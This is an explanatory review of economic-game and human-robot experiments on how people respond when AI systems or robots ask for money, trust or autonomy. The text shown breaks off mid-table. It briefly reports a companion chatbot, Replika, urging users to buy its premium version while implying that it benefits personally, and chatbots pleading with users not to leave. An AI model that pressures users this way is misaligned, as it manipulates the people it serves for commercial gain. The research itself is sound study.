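# How people respond when AI systems ask for resources, trust or autonomy

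## What counts as a request from an AI system, and how responses are measured

Requests from AI systems and robots include a companion chatbot asking its user not to leave yet, a coding agent asking for permission to delete a folder, and a laboratory robot, scripted by a researcher, asking a visitor not to switch it off. Economists, psychologists and specialists in human-robot interaction study how people respond, using money games, staged encounters, records from commercial products and opinion surveys. Most of these methods come from older research on requests between people, and how far those findings apply to machines is an open question.

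How people respond to requests from AI systems matters because a company can profit from requests that its users grant without much thought, and a safety check that depends on a person's approval provides little protection if the person approves everything.

### Requests, appeals and grants

A *request* is any message in which an AI system or robot asks a person to give, allow or refrain from something. The message may be prewritten or generated by a language model, and the term applies whether or not anything in the system wants the outcome. The *appeal* consists of the reasons and tone that come with the request. "Give me five of your ten dollars" is a bare request. Adding "my battery is failing and I need a new one" gives a stated need, a statement of what the system lacks and why it needs it. Adding "you have everything and I have nothing" makes a fairness appeal, a claim that the system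 is being treated unfairly. Politeness, humour and guilt are appeals too. To *grant* a request is to do or allow what the system asked for, so ticking "I would probably help" in a survey does not count as granting it.

AI systems ask for resources, trust or autonomy. Resources are money, time and effort, which the person gives up at once and a researcher can count. Trust covers believing a claim, handing over personal data and giving the system a second chance after an error; in each case the person risks harm that may never happen. Autonomy covers permission to act and being left switched on, and the consequences for the person depend on what the system does next. A system can ask for more than one of these in a single message. When a coding agent asks its user to approve a command, it asks for autonomy, but a user who cannot understand the command also has to trust the agent's description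 of it.

It also matters where the wording came from. When an experimenter scripts the request, participants are randomly assigned to a version, and everyone in a group gets the same wording. Some of these studies use a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person operates a robot that looks autonomous. When the request is part of a product's design, a company chose the words and the timing, often with a commercial aim, and the people who see it have chosen to use the product. Requests that a language model generates in conversation are the hardest to study, because the wording depends on what the user has just written. A lonely user may draw a warmer plea from the model and may also be more inclined to stay, so a link between warm pleas and longer chats need not mean that the pleas made the chats longer.

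### What researchers count

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up | The sum, or share of a sum, that a person hands over | The motive, and whom the person believes the money reaches |
| Compliance rate | The share of people who do what the request asks | People who avoided the request, and how willingly the others complied |
| Hesitation time | Seconds before the person acts, for instance before pressing an off switch | Whether sympathy, surprise or confusion caused the delay |
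| Messages after a goodbye | What a user goes on writing after announcing departure | Whether pleasure, politeness, guilt or anger kept the user there |
| Approval rate | The share of permission prompts that a user accepts | Whether the user read the prompt, and whether the action deserved approval |
| Questionnaire ratings | Reported sympathy, trust or liking | What the person would give up for the system |
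| Vignette answers | Judgements of a described situation | Behaviour when the system is present and the answer has a cost |

Money seems the firmest of these measures, though much depends on whether it is real. *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients* (Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee, 2026) reviews games between human players and notes that people are much more likely to offer nothing when the money is real. Even real gifts can be hard to interpret, because a participant who has just been handed money to divide may conclude that dividing it is the point of the exercise. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) examined this by letting players take money from the other player as well as give it.

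Compliance rates can mislead when they leave out people who avoid the request. Bruttel, Stolley and Utikal (2018), in *Getting a Yes. An Experiment on the Power of Asking*, describe a field experiment in which fund-raisers at the doors of a supermarket either stood silent or said "please give". Asking aloud greatly increased both the share of passers-by who donated and the average donation, but it also led some shoppers to use a different door. Counting donations only among people who heard the request would leave out those shoppers, just as counting only users who answer a chatbot's request leaves out anyone who has deleted the app.

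Vignettes, in which participants only imagine an encounter, need the most caution, because people's opinions of a described robot are weak evidence of how they would treat one they met. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 146 studies that compared people's responses to a machine partner with their responses to a human partner who performed equally well. It reports each gap as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In imagined encounters, participants rated machines well below humans on qualities such as rapport, empathy and attention to the customer (*g* = −0.71). When participants interacted in real time, the gap was close to zero (0.08). The gap in blame and credit was also smaller in live encounters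 (−0.19) than in imagined ones (−0.63). These are comparisons between different studies, and for blame and credit every imagined encounter took place online and every live one in a laboratory, so the setting may account for part of the difference.

### Three money games

Much of the evidence on resources and trust comes from three games that economists designed for human players.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the share they are given. A player who cared only about money would keep everything. According to Dev and colleagues, only about 40% of people do so in the standard version, and the average gift was 28.35% and 29.56% of the sum in two meta-analyses. Because the recipient can't respond, the giver has no strategic reason to share, so the gift reflects something like generosity or obedience to a norm.

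In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing, so a low offer is risky. A 2004 meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen found that proposers offer about 40% of the sum on average and responders reject about 16% of offers. Responders who reject an unfair split give up money to punish the proposer, which makes the game useful for testing whether people resent unfairness from a machine.

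In the trust game, a sender passes some money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, usually by three, and the partner decides how much to return. The sender risks losing money by relying on the partner's goodwill. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Johnson and Mislin found that senders pass on about half of what they have and partners return about 37% of what they receive.

The average share people offer depends on how the experiment is set up. Bechler, Green and Myerson, in *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount*, found that people offer a smaller share as the sum grows and as the other player becomes more socially distant. Comparing a machine with a human in the same experiment is therefore safer than comparing what a machine receives with a textbook figure.

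The best-known formal account of this behaviour is the inequality-aversion model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For two players it reads:

*U* = own − α × max(other − own, 0) − β × max(own − other, 0)

*U* is the player's satisfaction with the outcome, and "own" and "other" are the two payoffs. The parameter α measures how much the player dislikes ending up behind, and β how much the player dislikes ending up ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1, so nobody minds being ahead more than being behind, and nobody would throw away a dollar just to reduce a lead.

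If a giver keeps 8 of 10 dollars and hands over 2, the gap is 6 dollars. A giver with β = 0.25 values this split at 8 − 0.25 × 6 = 6.50, keeping everything at 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 7.50 and an even split at 5, so this giver keeps everything. The order reverses when β exceeds 0.5. With β = 0.6, for example, keeping everything is worth 4, the 8–2 split 4.40 and the even split 5. In an ultimatum game, the responder would value the same 2 dollars at 2 − 6α. This value is negative if α exceeds one third, and the responder would then prefer that both get nothing.

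The formula has no term for anything the recipient says. Yamamori, Kato and colleagues (2004), in *Voice Matters in a Dictator Game*, point out that models of this type therefore predict that asking has no effect, and they show that models based on returning kindness for kindness make the same prediction for the dictator game. The formula also needs a second payoff. If a robot "receives" 2 dollars that go back into the experimenter's drawer, it is unclear whose payoff counts as "other". The design of any such study therefore includes the *beneficiary*, meaning whoever actually ends up with a machine player's money. Without a beneficiary, the giver cannot be ahead of anyone, and a strict reading of the model predicts that the giver keeps all 10 dollars.

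### What happens when a person asks

*The power of asking* (Andreoni and Rao, 2011) found that people gave more when the recipient could ask. Its 238 participants played a dictator game over 10 dollars, and the experiment varied who could write to whom. Givers passed on 15% of the money when no one could write, and 24% when the recipient could send a written message and name a sum. They passed on 30% when the recipient asked and the giver then replied along with the money, and 27% when the giver wrote first and the recipient answered before the final decision. When only the giver could write, givers passed on 6%, often with an apology.

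The plain request most resembles a machine's request to a user, but its result is the least certain. Only 40 people took part, half of them givers, and the rise from 15% to 24% is statistically significant only when the analysis excludes requests for more than half. The clear gains came from two-way exchanges.

The amount recipients asked for mattered more than how they asked. Most recipients (59%) asked for exactly half, and givers granted 39% of those requests in full. Recipients who asked for more than half got it 5% of the time and received 14.7% on average, about what they would have received without asking. Those who asked for an even split received 32.9% on average. Seven student raters classified the messages by content, and when Andreoni and Rao held the requested amount constant, flattery, stated need and appeals to fairness made no significant difference.

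Andreoni and Rao think that a request works by making the giver consider the recipient's position. To test this, they had 40 further participants fill in decision forms for both roles before learning which one they would play. Givers who could write but heard nothing from the recipient passed on 22%, compared with 6% for givers in the same position who had not rehearsed the other role. We can't tell from the data whether this happened because givers cared about the other person or because they found it harder to fool themselves about their own selfishness. The difference matters for requests from machines, because a giver may not think a machine has a position to imagine but may still not want to see themselves as stingy.

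Yamamori and colleagues paired 80 students in a classroom at the University of Tokyo and had one student in each pair decide how much of 1,000 yen to give the other. Thirty-nine pairs gave usable data. The recipient could state the minimum he or she was willing to receive, or stay silent, and the giver wrote down in advance an offer for every possible demand. The offers in their raw data average 126 yen for silence, 315 yen for a demand of 500 and 172 yen for a demand of 1,000. Offers rose almost one for one with demands up to about half the money, then fell.

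The 39 givers fell into three groups, which the averages don't show. Nine gave little or nothing, whatever the demand. Sixteen met demands of up to half and cut their offers when the demand rose further. The other fourteen also met demands of up to half, but then held their offers there. Yamamori, Kato and colleagues (2007) conclude in the published version, *Voice matters in a dictator game*, that no giver was both generous and indifferent to the demand. The method probably exaggerates the effect. Filling in twelve offers side by side encourages people to make them differ, and silence here meant declining a chance to speak, which some givers may have taken as modesty or lack of interest.

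In *Requests and social distance in dictator games*, Rankin (2006) let recipients request a sum but say nothing else. According to Bruttel and colleagues, requests for up to half the money raised giving above the level in a game without requests, while larger requests lowered it. Andreoni and Rao note that the requests raised giving between anonymous players but reduced it when the players met face to face. Rankin's explanation is that a demand can displace the goodwill people already feel when they see the other player. People's responses to a talking robot in the same room and to a line of text on a phone may differ in the same way.

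Requests can also backfire when the person who decides has no stake in the outcome. In the experiments in *Fairness and persuasion. How stakeholder communication affects impartial decision making*, a neutral third player divided the money. Players who stated their opinion beforehand received significantly less than players in a version without communication. The deciders followed moderate requests and largely ignored high ones.

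### Why silence is a poor comparison

All these experiments compare a message with no message, and a message changes several things at once. The giver learns that somebody is there and what they expect, reads a number and a reason, and notices a tone. If giving rises, any of these could be the cause. An experiment in which a robot begs for its life in one group and says nothing in the other has the same defect. It can show that speaking had an effect, but not whether the begging itself was responsible.

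Two findings from human players suggest that the parts of a request have separate effects. In the experiments reported in *The values of ex-ante and ex-post communication in dictator games*, giving rose just as much when the recipient's message arrived after the decision as when it arrived before. A message cannot persuade a giver who has not yet read it, so knowing that the recipient will have a say must explain some of the increase. Bruttel and colleagues also review an experiment in which people other than the recipient wrote the messages, which kept the content but removed the personal link between the two players. The content and the link had effects of similar size.

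Bruttel and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to keeping the request the same while varying the reasons for it. A giver with 50 points could give up 10 to increase a recipient's points from 20 to 40, so the recipient's message could ask for only one thing. Each of the 126 givers read a different message from each new recipient, producing about 1,800 decisions about 123 messages. Givers gave up the points in 31.0% of cases in the first round, when there was no message, and in 47.7% of cases afterwards.

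Here the content of the message mattered. A message that all raters classed as explaining a need was nearly 11 percentage points more likely to get a yes than one that no rater classed that way. Humour added about 12 points, as did reminding givers of their power and responsibility, though the effect of the reminder came entirely from women. Appeals to equality or decency had no significant effect, and neither did the word "please". Bruttel and colleagues also review a study from outside the laboratory, of people asking strangers on Reddit for a free pizza, in which signs of hardship improved the odds but politeness did not.

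This is better evidence on stated need than the null result of Andreoni and Rao, whose sample was far smaller and whose numerical requests may have masked the effect of the words. However, the round without messages always came first, so practice or a wish to please the experimenters could explain part of the jump from 31% to 48%. The recipients also chose their own arguments, and those who explained a need may have written better messages in ways that the raters did not code. The statistical controls for length, spelling and smileys cover only some of those differences.

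### Two expectations about machines

One school of thought expects most of this to transfer. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people automatically apply social rules such as politeness and reciprocity to computers, even though they know a computer is not a person. Under this hypothesis, known as "computers are social actors", a few human-like cues, such as language or a voice, are enough to trigger the habit. On this view, a robot's stated need should prompt people to help for much the same reason as a beggar's. Asking participants whether robots have needs would not explain their response, because it does not depend on their beliefs.

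The rival expectation is that people care less when no person gains or loses. Generosity, guilt and fairness concern somebody's welfare, and a program has no material needs. People may still cooperate with a machine when it serves their own ends, but they should give it little and feel free to refuse. Zhou and colleagues describe a middle position, the threshold model of social influence, in which automatic reactions are the same for both kinds of partner but deliberate ones are stronger when people believe the partner is human. If that is right, two measures taken in one experiment can give different results. For example, a participant may hesitate before switching off a robot that pleads, then decline to spend a dollar on it.

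The pooled results of Zhou and colleagues favour the second expectation for resources. People behaved less prosocially toward machine partners, by a medium-to-large margin (*g* = −0.65), and showed less moral engagement, which includes guilt (−0.38). But behavioural trust, meaning actual reliance on the partner under risk, was almost the same for machines and people (−0.02), as was willingness to disclose personal information (0.03). So a machine may do as well as a person when it asks for data, but it does worse when it asks for money. The evidence on giving is limited because it rests on nine studies that mix dictator games with tasks such as adapting to a partner's perspective.

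These figures compare giving to people with giving to machines, and a lower level of giving to machines does not show that a machine's appeal fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stating a need raises gifts to a person from 24% to 30% and gifts to a robot from 12% to 18%. The robot still receives less, but its appeal works as well as the person's because both raise giving by six percentage points. If gifts to the robot stayed at 12%, its appeal would have no effect. Only an experiment that varies both the stated reason and the sender can distinguish these cases.

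Such an experiment would fix the amount requested, say 5 of 10 dollars, and randomly assign participants to one of five conditions: no message, the bare request, or the request with a stated need, a fairness appeal, or a neutral sentence of the same length. Within each condition, half would deal with a person and half with a machine, and everyone would learn who keeps the money. The difference in responses between no message and the bare request measures the effect of asking, and the difference between the neutral sentence and the stated need measures the effect of the reason. Comparing these differences for the two senders shows whether people treat a machine's request as they treat a person's. The design requires ten groups, or 1,000 participants at 100 per group, and twice as many if the beneficiary also varies. By comparison, the average sample in the studies that Zhou and colleagues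 pooled was 164.

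## Dividing money with a robot

Students in India and the Netherlands gave robots about a third of a small sum of real money when asked how much they would give. Other students gave only about half as much when first asked whether they wanted to give anything. Dev and colleagues found this in dictator games with 18 commercially available robots, whereas earlier experiments had often used just one or two.

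### Offers to 18 robots

The robots included Sophia (a humanoid with a lifelike face), the robot dog Aibo, and surgical and industrial machines. Each participant saw a photograph of every robot, rated it on 12 questions and decided how much of 250 rupees (about three US dollars) or 10 euros to give it.

| Study | Students | Money | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 in India | Imaginary | 48% |
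| 2 | 42 in India, 42 in the Netherlands | Imaginary | 48% |
| 3 | 36 in India, 34 in the Netherlands | Real | 35% |
| 4 | 31 in India, 44 in the Netherlands | Real, after a yes-or-no question | 18% |

When the money was real, Dev and colleagues told participants that they would receive the amount they had kept in one of their 18 decisions, chosen at random. The researchers do not describe in the article's main text what they told participants about the robot's share.

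Dev and colleagues consider the 35% close to the roughly 30% that people give to other people. The comparison is loose because none of the four studies included a human recipient.

In Study 4, students first answered yes or no to the question "Would you like to give money to this robot?" They said yes in 38.8% of cases. The median offer was zero, so the 18% average must include the refusals. Dividing 18% by 38.8% suggests that students who said yes gave about 46%. The average therefore seems to be low because many students refused when they had an easy chance to, rather than because those who gave money gave little. Different students took part in Studies 3 and 4, so differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.

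Dev and colleagues accept that participants in Studies 1 to 3 may have given more because they felt expected to share, which makes the 35% weak evidence of goodwill toward robots. If people feel the same pressure outside the laboratory, a machine that asks "how much?" may collect more than one that first asks "would you like to give?"

### Likeable, human-like or useful

The 12 ratings fell into three groups. Likeability covered how friendly or creepy the robot seemed and whether the participant wanted to touch or own it. Anthropomorphism covered how physically humanlike it was and how able it seemed to plan and feel. Social function covered whether the participant would let it vacuum, cook or care for the family. Each group predicted offers independently of the other two, and likeability was the strongest predictor. Across Studies 2 to 4, participants offered about a third of a standard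 deviation more to a robot they rated one standard deviation higher on likeability. The equivalent increase was 0.13 standard deviations for each of the other two groups.

The choice of robot had less influence on whether people gave at all, since most participants gave either to every robot or to none.

In an earlier survey, *Behavioral-economic Games with Commercially Available Robots*, De Kleijn, Dev and Mukherjee (2024) asked 361 Indian engineering students to divide an imaginary 250 rupees with a robot. Students offered half the money on average, with average offers ranging from 31% for Cubelets, a set of robotic blocks, to 74% for Sophia. Those who gave the highest answer to "Would you want to have this robot?" offered about 42 percentage points more than those who gave the lowest. The difference was about 20 points for "Can this robot feel emotions?"

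Students' offers were more closely related to their wish to own the robot than to their belief in its feelings, which suggests that some of them thought they were being asked what the robot was worth. If they had given because they thought a robot might suffer from going without, belief in its feelings should have mattered more. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody randomly assigned robots to be likeable. Most participants also rated each robot just before making their offer, which may have prompted them to base the offer on the ratings. The only exceptions were about half the participants in Study 1 of Dev and colleagues, who made the offer first.

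### Gifts and bargaining offers

Anthropomorphism did not predict gifts in an experiment with machines that were physically present. In *Anthropomorphization of artificial agents leads to fair and strategic, but not altruistic behavior* (2019), de Kleijn, van Es and colleagues randomly assigned 136 participants in Leiden to face a woman working for the researchers, a robot with a head and large eyes, a spider-like robot or a laptop. They analysed only the data from the 120 women. Each participant divided 10 euros in a dictator game, then made offers in eight rounds of the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can refuse. The researchers paid out 18.75% of the participants' winnings.

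In the dictator game, participants gave the human an average of 45.4% of the money and the robot with a head 34.2%, the lowest average of the four opponents. How human-like participants considered their opponent had no significant relation to how much they gave. The pattern was reversed in the ultimatum game, where the type of opponent made no significant difference but participants who saw their opponent as more human-like offered somewhat more. The questionnaire items with the most influence described the opponent as ambitious, as having a goal and as understanding language.

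This is the basis for the claim that anthropomorphism leads to fair and strategic behaviour but not to altruism. A player who thinks a machine has goals may expect it to reject a poor offer, which is a reason to offer more only when the machine can reject. The evidence is thin. Perceived human-likeness explained about 4% of the variation in ultimatum offers, and participants filled in the questionnaires after the games. The researchers had programmed the machines to reject offers below 30%, so rejections may have led players both to raise their later offers and to see the machine as having goals.

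The result also differs from that of Dev and colleagues, who found that anthropomorphism predicted dictator offers. In their studies each person compared 18 very different robots, whereas each participant in Leiden met only one opponent. When comparing several robots, people may give more to the most human-like one, even if those who generally humanise machines are no more generous to them than other people are.

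*Effects of morality and reputation on sharing behaviors in human-robot teams* reports a wider gap in another experiment. Participants shared an average of 27.5 with humans and 10.6 with robots, but the sample was small and the amounts varied widely between participants.

### Money or electricity

*The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* (Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel, 2019) describes an experiment in which people divided money with a robot after working on a task alongside it, and raises the objection that it is unclear what the robot would use the money for. Most people seem to share this doubt. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) cites a survey in which 299 people rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that machines need or desire money. The average was 26, compared with 83 for humans. Agreement rose to 65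 when the statement was that machines can behave as if they desire money because someone programmed them that way. Many people would therefore reject a robot's claim that it needs money before considering whether to help.

People might find it more reasonable to give a robot something it can use. In *Sharing electricity over money*, Potinteu, Said and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking people outside the game to judge possible outcomes of a dictator game between a person and a robot. The first study, with 117 participants, covered money and access to electricity, and the second, with 310, added food and electronic tools. Across both studies, only about 24% of responses favoured giving the robot nothing. Participants agreed more readily to sharing electricity than money, and those who considered robots trustworthy tended to favour larger shares.

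The preference for sharing electricity over money is the closest available evidence that a robot's needs affect what people will share with it. People were also less willing to share food than electricity, which is consistent with this. But they were somewhat more willing to share electronic tools than electricity, which fits less well because a robot can run without extra tools but not without power. Participants may have been judging what suits a robot rather than what it lacks. Electricity also differs from money in other ways, since access to a socket costs little and people are used to plugging machines in.

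Helping a robot to work may also benefit its owner. Dev and colleagues review a 2019 experiment by Onnasch and Roesler on donations to the small humanoid robot NAO. Describing the robot in human terms had no effect, but emphasising its ability to do particular tasks made people more willing to help. A person who pays for a robot's battery for that reason is maintaining a tool, and a plea from the robot might work by reminding the person that the tool will otherwise stop working.

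Participants in the study by Potinteu and colleagues also gave up nothing of their own. In the games run by Dev and colleagues, offers fell by 13 percentage points when the money was real, so people are probably less willing to pay for a robot's electricity than to agree that the robot should get it.

### Whether a robot would mind getting less

A robot's appeal to fairness assumes that unfair treatment matters to it. Ayalon, Hok and colleagues (2023), in *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, asked 273 children aged four to nine whether unfair treatment would matter to a robot. In the story, two recipients had done a good job of clearing up, but the experimenter had only one sticker. The experimenter could give it to a particular child or throw it away, and gave it to the child. The other recipient, either a second child or a robot, would have got nothing either way, so the story separates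 concern about unequal treatment from concern about making somebody worse off.

The children rated fairness from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (very fair), and also rated on a four-point scale how angry the recipient without a sticker would be. In the first experiment, 139 children in the United States saw only a picture of the robot. They considered the outcome less unfair when a robot got no sticker (2.05) than when a child got none (1.53), but expected the robot to be about as angry as the child (3.17 for the robot, 3.28 for the child).

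In the second experiment, 134 children in Israel first watched an 11-second video of the robot moving stiffly, and each child judged both versions of the story. This time they expected less anger from the robot (2.59) than from the child (3.31). The gap depended on age:

| Age | Expected anger of the robot | Expected anger of the child |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 3.15 | 3.20 |
| 8–9 | 1.78 | 3.59 |

The youngest children might well believe a robot that complained about its share, but the oldest would not expect it to have the feeling it claimed. Even so, children aged eight and nine rated the fairness of the robot's treatment at 2.78 on average, slightly below "a little fair". Some of them seem to have objected to the unequal treatment without thinking the robot would be upset.

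The country, the video and the design all changed between the experiments, so the clearer differences in the second may not be due to the video. A sticker is also no more useful to a robot than money is. It is unknown whether children would judge it more harshly if a robot lost battery charge instead.

### Who receives the machine's money

Researchers have rarely told participants what happens to the money a robot receives in an experiment. Von Schenk and colleagues examined the instructions of 160 earlier experiments with machine players. In 132, researchers told participants nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings. In only nine did they pay the earnings to a person. In 14 they said that the machine earned the money, and in five that nobody did.

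Von Schenk and colleagues then tested whether this information matters. They recruited 1,198 people in the United States, of whom 899 made decisions for real money. Each of these participants made 30 choices between one division of money that favoured them and another that was better for the other player. Some played a dictator game. Others played a game in which the partner could first hand them the decision, so that they could return a kind or unkind act. The results for the two games together were:

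| Who received the other player's earnings | Unselfish choices |
|---|---|
| A human player | 29.9% |
| An uninvolved person, through a machine player | 24.3% |
| The machine's programmer | 23.5% |
| The machine itself | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 9.4% |
| Participants received no information | 14.5% |

People made unselfish choices about six percentage points less often when a machine stood between them and a human beneficiary, and a further 10 to 15 points less often when there was no human beneficiary. Most of the difference in how people treated humans and machines in this experiment therefore depended on whether a person gained.

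In the inequality-aversion model, the formula for a player who is ahead rearranges to (1 − β) × own + β × other, so β is the weight the player puts on the other's money. Giving up an amount *c* to raise the other's payoff by one pound is worthwhile if (1 − β) × *c* is less than β, which means *c* must be less than β / (1 − β).

Von Schenk and colleagues estimated β at 0.35 toward a human player, so the average participant would give up a little over 50 pence for another person to receive a pound. Toward a machine with a human beneficiary, β was about 0.25, so the average participant would give up roughly 30 pence. When the machine kept the money, when nobody received it, or when participants had no information, β was between −0.01 and 0.05, and they would give up about 5 pence at most. This is close to the model's prediction that nobody shares when no second person has a payoff.

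The small amount of sharing that remained may have had motives other than kindness to the machine. Some participants apparently preferred the larger total, whoever received it. When the unselfish option did not raise the total and no person would benefit, participants chose it only 3% to 5% of the time, and the researchers attribute these choices to confusion or a wish to look good to the experimenter.

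The researchers also sorted participants into behavioural types and labelled one type "spiteful", meaning people who try to stay ahead of their partner. This type made up 11% of those who played with a human and 55% of those who played with a machine and knew that nobody received its money. The label is misleading for the second group, because withholding money from the machine harmed no one.

People who were not told what happened to the machine's money behaved almost exactly like those who knew that the machine kept it. When asked afterwards, 42% of these uninformed players said that the money was not paid out and 4% that the experimenters kept it. Among another 150 people who read the same instructions without playing, 18% said that it was not paid out and 21% that the experimenters kept it. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players believed what suited them, since it is easier to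 keep money that would otherwise go to nobody. The players may also have formed this belief after the game, to justify their choices.

Across earlier studies, Zhou and colleagues found that people were less generous toward machines, perhaps partly because they believed nobody would benefit. In the study by Dev and colleagues, a gift of 35% could mean that participants felt sympathy for a robot, wanted to support its maker or were just doing what the question asked.

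The beneficiary can be just as unclear when a commercial chatbot asks for money. Von Schenk and colleagues asked Replika, a companion chatbot, whether they should buy its premium version. The reply encouraged them to buy it and indicated that the chatbot would personally benefit. ChatGPT's reply to a similar question made no direct recommendation and stated that the chatbot would not personally benefit, but it did not mention that OpenAI would earn the money. The experiment suggests that people give more when they know a person gains, but the people who gained were another participant and one of the researchers. People may be less generous toward a large company.

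### Recipients that do not ask

In most of these games the recipient says nothing. Dev and colleagues showed photographs, and the machines in the 2019 Leiden experiment neither moved nor spoke. The games measure what people give when an experimenter asks on a machine's behalf. They can't show whether people would give a different amount if the machine gave its own reasons.

General, non-exhaustive searches found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which a machine recipient states a need. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) did vary the recipient's behaviour. Participants estimated numbers of dots and then divided resources with a human or an AI system. Their divisions depended more on whether the recipient's estimates agreed with their own than on whether the recipient was human.

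An older experiment, reported in *Influence of perspective taking through robotic virtual agents on prosocial behavior* (2022), came close to testing how people treat a machine in need. The robot recipient had a low battery, but the researchers asked participants to divide 1,000 yen, not electricity, and did not mention the battery in the question. They also told participants that the money "needs to be shared", which makes giving nothing look like a mistake.

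*Assessing the effect of dialogue on altruism toward future generations* tested whether people give more after talking with the recipient. Participants played a dictator game with Telenoid, an android that the researchers described as controlled by an AI living in a simulation of the future. They then talked with it and played again, and on average they gave more the second time. The conversation always came between the two rounds, so practice or a wish to please the researchers could also explain the increase.

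*The effect of conversation on altruism*, a later study, made the beneficiary explicit. The researchers placed 1,000 yen in coins on the table and told participants that their opponent represented an environmental charity. They chose a charity because its work would benefit people in the future, whom the researchers could not pay directly. The charity was a plausible recipient for the money, but participants who handed over coins may have been supporting it rather than responding to the speaker.

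## Bargaining with a machine

Both players' choices affect the outcome in bargaining, unlike in the dictator game, so a person has to guess what a machine will do as well as decide how much to care about its payoff.

Uncooperative behaviour towards a machine is hard to interpret because the person may doubt that the machine will cooperate, or may expect it to cooperate and see a chance to profit. A promise from the machine could win over someone who doubts it, but would only reassure someone who plans to exploit it that they can.

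### ChatGPT as a stand-in for another person

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five two-player games online. ChatGPT sometimes made the partner's decision, but the partner was always a real person who received the money, which removes most of the doubt about who benefits from a machine's earnings. About 1,900 participants gave two answers in each situation, one for when the partner decided personally and one for when ChatGPT decided for the partner.

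Two of the games were the ultimatum game and a simplified trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players chose at the same moment whether to cooperate. They earned 5 points each if both cooperated and 3 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator 1, so defecting paid more whatever the partner did. In the stag hunt, players earned 8 each if both cooperated and 4 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator 1. In the coordination game, each player picked one of five planets, and both earned 5 points if their choices matched and 2 if they didn't.

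| Decision | Toward a person | Toward ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sender passes on the money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: points returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: picks the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: points offered, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

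People treated ChatGPT somewhat worse in every game. The lowest acceptable offer hardly changed, and the other differences were small, between 0.14 and 0.26 standard deviations.

Wrong expectations explain part of the pattern. In the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 8, so nobody can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. Cooperating earns more on average whenever the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. ChatGPT cooperated every time, so participants who defected gave up money. They had better reason to doubt ChatGPT in the coordination game, where it rarely chose the most popular planet.

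In the second half of the trust game, partners decided how much to return if the sender had already passed on the money. They returned less when ChatGPT had made the sender's decision. Doubt can't explain this, because partners had nothing left to predict. The drop was only 0.2 points, perhaps because a person would receive the returned money either way.

Some participants could shape ChatGPT's decisions by answering seven questions about themselves, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism. Their partners treated this personalised version no better than the standard one. People who had used ChatGPT before reacted much like those who had not. But the experiment used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, and people may now expect language models to behave differently.

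### When the partner might be a machine

The penalty disappeared when participants did not know whether ChatGPT or the partner had made the decision. Dvorak and colleagues summarise all the choices in an index that rises as players' decisions do more to increase payoffs. Among people who knew whether their partner had delegated, the index was 0.71 toward a partner who decided personally and 0.63 toward ChatGPT. In the groups where partners could delegate secretly, they did so 41% of the time. If participants had allowed for this, the index would have been about 0.68 (0.59 × 0.71 + 0.41 × 0.63). It was actually 0.71, the same as toward a partner known to have decided personally.

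Participants were aware that others might delegate. When asked afterwards how likely this was, they gave an average rating of 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers conclude that people who are unsure whether they face a human or a machine behave as though they face a human, but do not establish why. People may feel that treating a person as a machine is worse than treating a machine as a person.

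The experiment's format could also explain the result. Participants who knew about the delegation answered for a person and for ChatGPT side by side, which may have suggested that the two answers should differ, while those who did not know gave only one answer.

An earlier experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) suggests that the format is only part of the explanation. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reports that participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. Bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but disclosing that they were bots removed this advantage. Because the experiment varied the label separately from the behaviour, the loss must come from what participants believed about their partner.

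A machine that asks for something may be easier to identify as a machine, because it has to use words. Dvorak and colleagues showed 647 people pairs of decisions, one made by another person and one by ChatGPT, and paid them for spotting ChatGPT's. When they saw only the decisions, these raters did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma. When they also saw the written reasons, they did better than chance in every game except the coordination game. ChatGPT's reasons tended to be technical and to mention expected payoffs, whereas people used simple language. Newer models may well write more convincing reasons.

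### Exploiting a cooperative AI

In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported that Americans were willing to exploit an AI agent they expected to cooperate. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the experiment in Japan and found much less sign of this (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025).

The samples were 604 people in the United States and 600 in Japan. Each person played one game, once, with either a human or an AI agent. The instructions said developers were designing the AI to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. The AI cooperated as often as the human players had.

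In this version of the trust game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or hand the choice to the second player. The second player then chose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with none for their partner.

| Cooperative choices | US, with a person | US, with AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
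| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
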